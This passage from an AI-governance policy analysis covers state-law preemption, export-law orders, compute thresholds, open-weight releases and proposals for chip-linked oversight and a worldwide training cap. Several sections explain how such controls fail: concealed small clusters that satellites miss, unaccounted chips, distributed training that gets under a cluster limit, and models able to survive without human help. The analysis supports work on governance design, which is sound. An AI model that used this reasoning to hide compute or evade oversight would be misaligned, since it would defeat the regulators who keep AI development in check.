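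They are less convincing on coercive powers. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight is little help when the pressure comes from the White House. Courts, time limits and a duty to give reasons protect a company better because they don't depend on the goodwill of the people giving the orders.

Refusing to create new powers wouldn't remove the risk either. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with an old export law and almost no procedure. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A well-defined power like this could leave officials less room for arbitrary action than they have now, though they might still avoid its limits by citing a different reason.

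### When a new president takes over

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department later abandoned its proposed rule to make the reporting duty permanent. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies had asked for changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law on defence production.

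A light burden and industry acceptance therefore did not protect a rule that depended on one president's signature. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule later that year is a similar case. SB 53 has been more durable because a president can't repeal a state law.

Executive policy can also change under the same president. Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. His successor could end the testing as quickly.

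### Congress and the state laws

A president can't revoke state laws by executive order, but Congress can override them with a federal law (preemption). Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules for a model they offer nationwide. Opponents fear that Congress will replace the state laws with little or nothing.

In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock say Congress had never blocked nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it federally. They accept that federal rules should eventually replace many state rules, but want Congress to pass the federal rules and the ban on state laws together. A ban passed on its own would probably stay in force for years, because Congress rarely legislates.

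The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

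Pressure can change a law without a court ruling, though. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since the state had already postponed the law in 2025.

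Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan compromise. Congress has been moving towards one, and each version has left the states with more power than the last.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ban in the budget bill | No enforcement of most of them for ten years |
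| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Overridden for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger laws stay, weaker ones give way |

The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill was narrower but specifically targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. In September, a Senate draft proposed letting the federal government block unsafe models while also overriding state laws, according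 to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

None of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But it can be hard to say which of two laws is stronger. Suppose a federal law required companies to report any theft of weights within 72 hours, and a state law required a report within 24 hours but only if someone had been hurt. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer thefts. A court would probably have to decide whether it survived.

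Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. Trump, who has called for a single federal standard, can still veto a bill that lets states go further. If the two sides can't agree, SB 53 will stay in force, and the New York and Illinois laws will begin to apply on 1 January as planned.

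## How the failure of one lever affects the others

A law can become ineffective while still in force because another lever has failed. SB 53 covers developers based on their training compute, so a company that learned to build a dangerous model with less compute might never have to report an incident.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of these connections. It lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

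| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training across many sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
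| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; shifts in world power | Company influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

Most of the political failures are easier to repair than the technical ones. For example, a country can rejoin an inspection agreement it has left, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better training method. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the paper gives no probabilities for the pathways.

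Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The 15 pathways are ways such a regime could fail. Barnett acknowledges that a government willing to accept less certainty would need fewer of these controls. SB 53's incident reports, for example, don't require anyone to know where every chip is.

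Barnett also marks which pathways can cause or worsen others. Eight of the other 14 can directly cause the development of a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which is one that could, as it is or after modification, do catastrophic harm or help build a model that could. A model that automates AI research would weaken any limits on research, because it could do the work of the people those limits apply to. The methods it developed would make the next dangerous model easier to train.

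### Many chips to train, few to run

Barnett wants governments to act before training because training a model takes 10,000 chips or more, mostly in a few large data centres. Once the model exists, a government has to control every small cluster that could run a copy.

Deleting the model would not solve this. An insider could have taken a copy before monitoring began, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. This lack of proof matters most for an international agreement, because a company that deletes a dangerous model reduces the danger even if the Chinese government doesn't believe the model is gone.

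A simple memory calculation supports the claim that running a model takes few chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for the one-terabyte open models that Barnett describes. But open models are growing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter took half a byte, a common level of compression, the weights would need 18 H100s. These would cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices, which a well-funded criminal gang could afford.

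But a few chips can run only a few copies of a model. That may be enough for hacking, where one copy can attack a company's network. AISI puts the cost of a long simulated attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at about $46. Automating a large research programme might take thousands of copies at once, which would need a data centre that governments could find. The asymmetry is therefore most worrying for abilities that let a single copy do great harm.

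Barnett also assumes that better methods will keep shrinking the cluster needed for training. The evidence for this is weaker at small scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all the improvements tested gave a combined gain of only about eightfold over older designs at 10^15 FLOP, far less than the study estimates for large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises the possibility that compute requirements fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but has too little data to test it. If so, the cluster needed for a given ability would shrink quickly at first and more slowly as it approached a size that someone could hide.

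### Cheaper training makes tracking harder

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by inspectors. The table combines the paper's findings with a calculation that assumes an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second for 60 days.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer could see | Ability fits if compute needs fall threefold a year | Ability fits if they fall tenfold a year |
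|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | After 1.4 years | After 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital | After 3.5 years | After 20 months |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | After 5.6 years | After 2.7 years |

A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in one sample but missed all four below that size. There are also far more small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A regulator trying to monitor a capability even on the smallest clusters would therefore have to check many more buildings, most of them unrelated to AI training.

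Someone who deliberately hides a cluster can probably build a larger one. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 20 clusters of 50,000 chips. There is no evidence that one group holds them all, but a register of new chips alone wouldn't be enough, because it would omit these.

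### Weak tests and open releases

A government that restricts access to a model has to know what the model can do, and it may not have long to find out. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. If they had found something alarming, the UK and US governments would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to wait.

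The following month another Chinese company, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, because it judged the model too good at hacking to release immediately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). How much warning defenders got depended on the company's own tests.

Poor tests can weaken compute rules too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revising a training threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. If developers have tuned their models to the test, regulators could lower the threshold too soon. Regulators also couldn't use a saturated test to detect that a more dangerous ability now takes less compute to reach.

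Once a developer has published the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, identity checks on closed models no longer keep that ability from criminals. This loss of protection can be partial. Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network, in one of ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, less than four months before Moonshot's release date for K3's weights. Even a one-in-ten success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

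Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The K3 results suggest that this was premature. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in the 41 tasks, running its own code on a target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. If K3 were released openly, restrictions would no longer limit access to the ability to attack small, weakly defended networks, but they could still limit access to the more advanced skill.

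### An illustration: one ability at three speeds

Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability is a closed one, released in January 2027 and trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows when an open model would match it and when somebody could train an equally capable model with compute below the legal threshold. The lags and rates come from the published ranges, and the dates are an illustration rather than a forecast.

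| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed lag of open models | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Assumed yearly fall in training compute | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
| Open model matches the ability | November 2027 | August 2027 | May 2027 |
| Training fits below 10^26 FLOP (American laws) | June 2028 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| Training fits below 10^25 FLOP (EU) | July 2030 | September 2028 | December 2027 |
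| Training takes 1,000 H100s for 60 days | December 2031 | May 2029 | May 2028 |

In all three cases the access restriction fails first. The American threshold fails within weeks of it in the middle and fast cases, while the EU's lower threshold lasts at least seven months longer. By the time shown in the last row, a group could train the model in a building that satellites can't distinguish from an ordinary one.

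The order of these events depends on how much compute the first model took. If it had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below the American threshold in less than four months at the middle rate, before any open model matched it. A lag of eight months, CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, would delay the open match only from August to September.

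The open model may also come from a training run that the law did not cover. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A company that releases a model like these could make an access restriction ineffective without having crossed any compute threshold.

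A government that relaxes its chip controls may also shorten the time its access restrictions work. If loopholes gave an open-weight developer five times as much compute, the gain would equal about eight months of progress at a tenfold yearly rate, slightly more than the whole lag in the middle case. The developer might not be able to use all the extra compute, since it would also need data and skilled staff.

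### Chips in return for oversight

Governments can also connect levers deliberately. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes making the supply of the newest chips conditional on accepting regulation. A company that refused to tell the government about its training runs could not buy enough chips for a large one, so officials would not have to detect an unreported run.

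The conditions would tighten over time. A company would first assess the risks of a planned training run, and might later need approval to start it. It would also have to protect its weights better, let auditors see anonymised reports on the use of its largest data centres, and share its safety tests. Eventually a regulator could decide whether it may release the model.

An international AI agency would set common standards across countries and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any country that didn't meet the standards. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties exports of nuclear material to IAEA safeguards.

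Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He also argues that chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, but this is less convincing because DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States had restricted the chips it trained on.

He wrote in September 2024, when he expected American export controls to grow stronger. Since then the United States has loosened some of them and approved H200 exports to China without requiring it to regulate frontier AI. The United States can't use those chips as a reward for regulation if it is already selling them, so the offer would now have to consist of Blackwell and later chips.

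Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division between countries that are allowed the chips and those that aren't. China could see the agreement as hostile although, unlike a plain ban, it would offer China a way to regain access. The time needed to reach an agreement is another problem. The IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections, while in the slow case above an ability reaches a 1,000-chip cluster five years after it first appears.

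### A worldwide cap on training

Other proposals would ban the largest training runs worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four of these proposals that specify a limit, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
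| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, but if methods become ten times more efficient each year, the lowest cap stays effective only three years longer. A low cap therefore only delays the point at which better methods make it ineffective.

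The MIRI treaty is meant to solve this by restricting research into more capable general AI and into training across many sites. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check that they weren't used for banned training.

The limit on clusters and the cap on training depend on each other. A cluster of sixteen H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But about 30 such clusters training one model together could reach it in two months, with chips costing about $15 million. The treaty's cap would therefore fail if research on distributed training continued.

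Scher and colleagues think governments could verify the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers the rarity of experts, the compute needed to test ideas and the likely automation of research. Automation could make the rarity of experts much less useful for verification. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and inspectors can't count copies of a model as easily as they can count people.

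### Who would enforce a cap, and at what cost

A cap would need to include nearly every country that could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without wider enforcement, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government has the political will for such a treaty today.

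The two countries would also have to let each other inspect military data centres and secret research programmes. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a file. A country that refused inspection might face sanctions or, in extreme cases, military force, and that threat could start the kind of conflict the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

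The halt could be very expensive, because investors have financed data centres expecting AI to keep improving. It could also last for decades and delay treatments that better models might have helped to find. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. Their argument depends on both the size of the risk and whether the treaty works. If a hidden project built superintelligence anyway, the world would have borne these losses without being protected.

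A cap would also concentrate power. Governments would know where the chips are and which researchers can advance AI, and the treaty's executive council would initially include only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This argument is in tension with their main fear that nobody could control one.

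They suggest limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. But narrow powers may not stay narrow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to cut Americans off from a model running in the United States.
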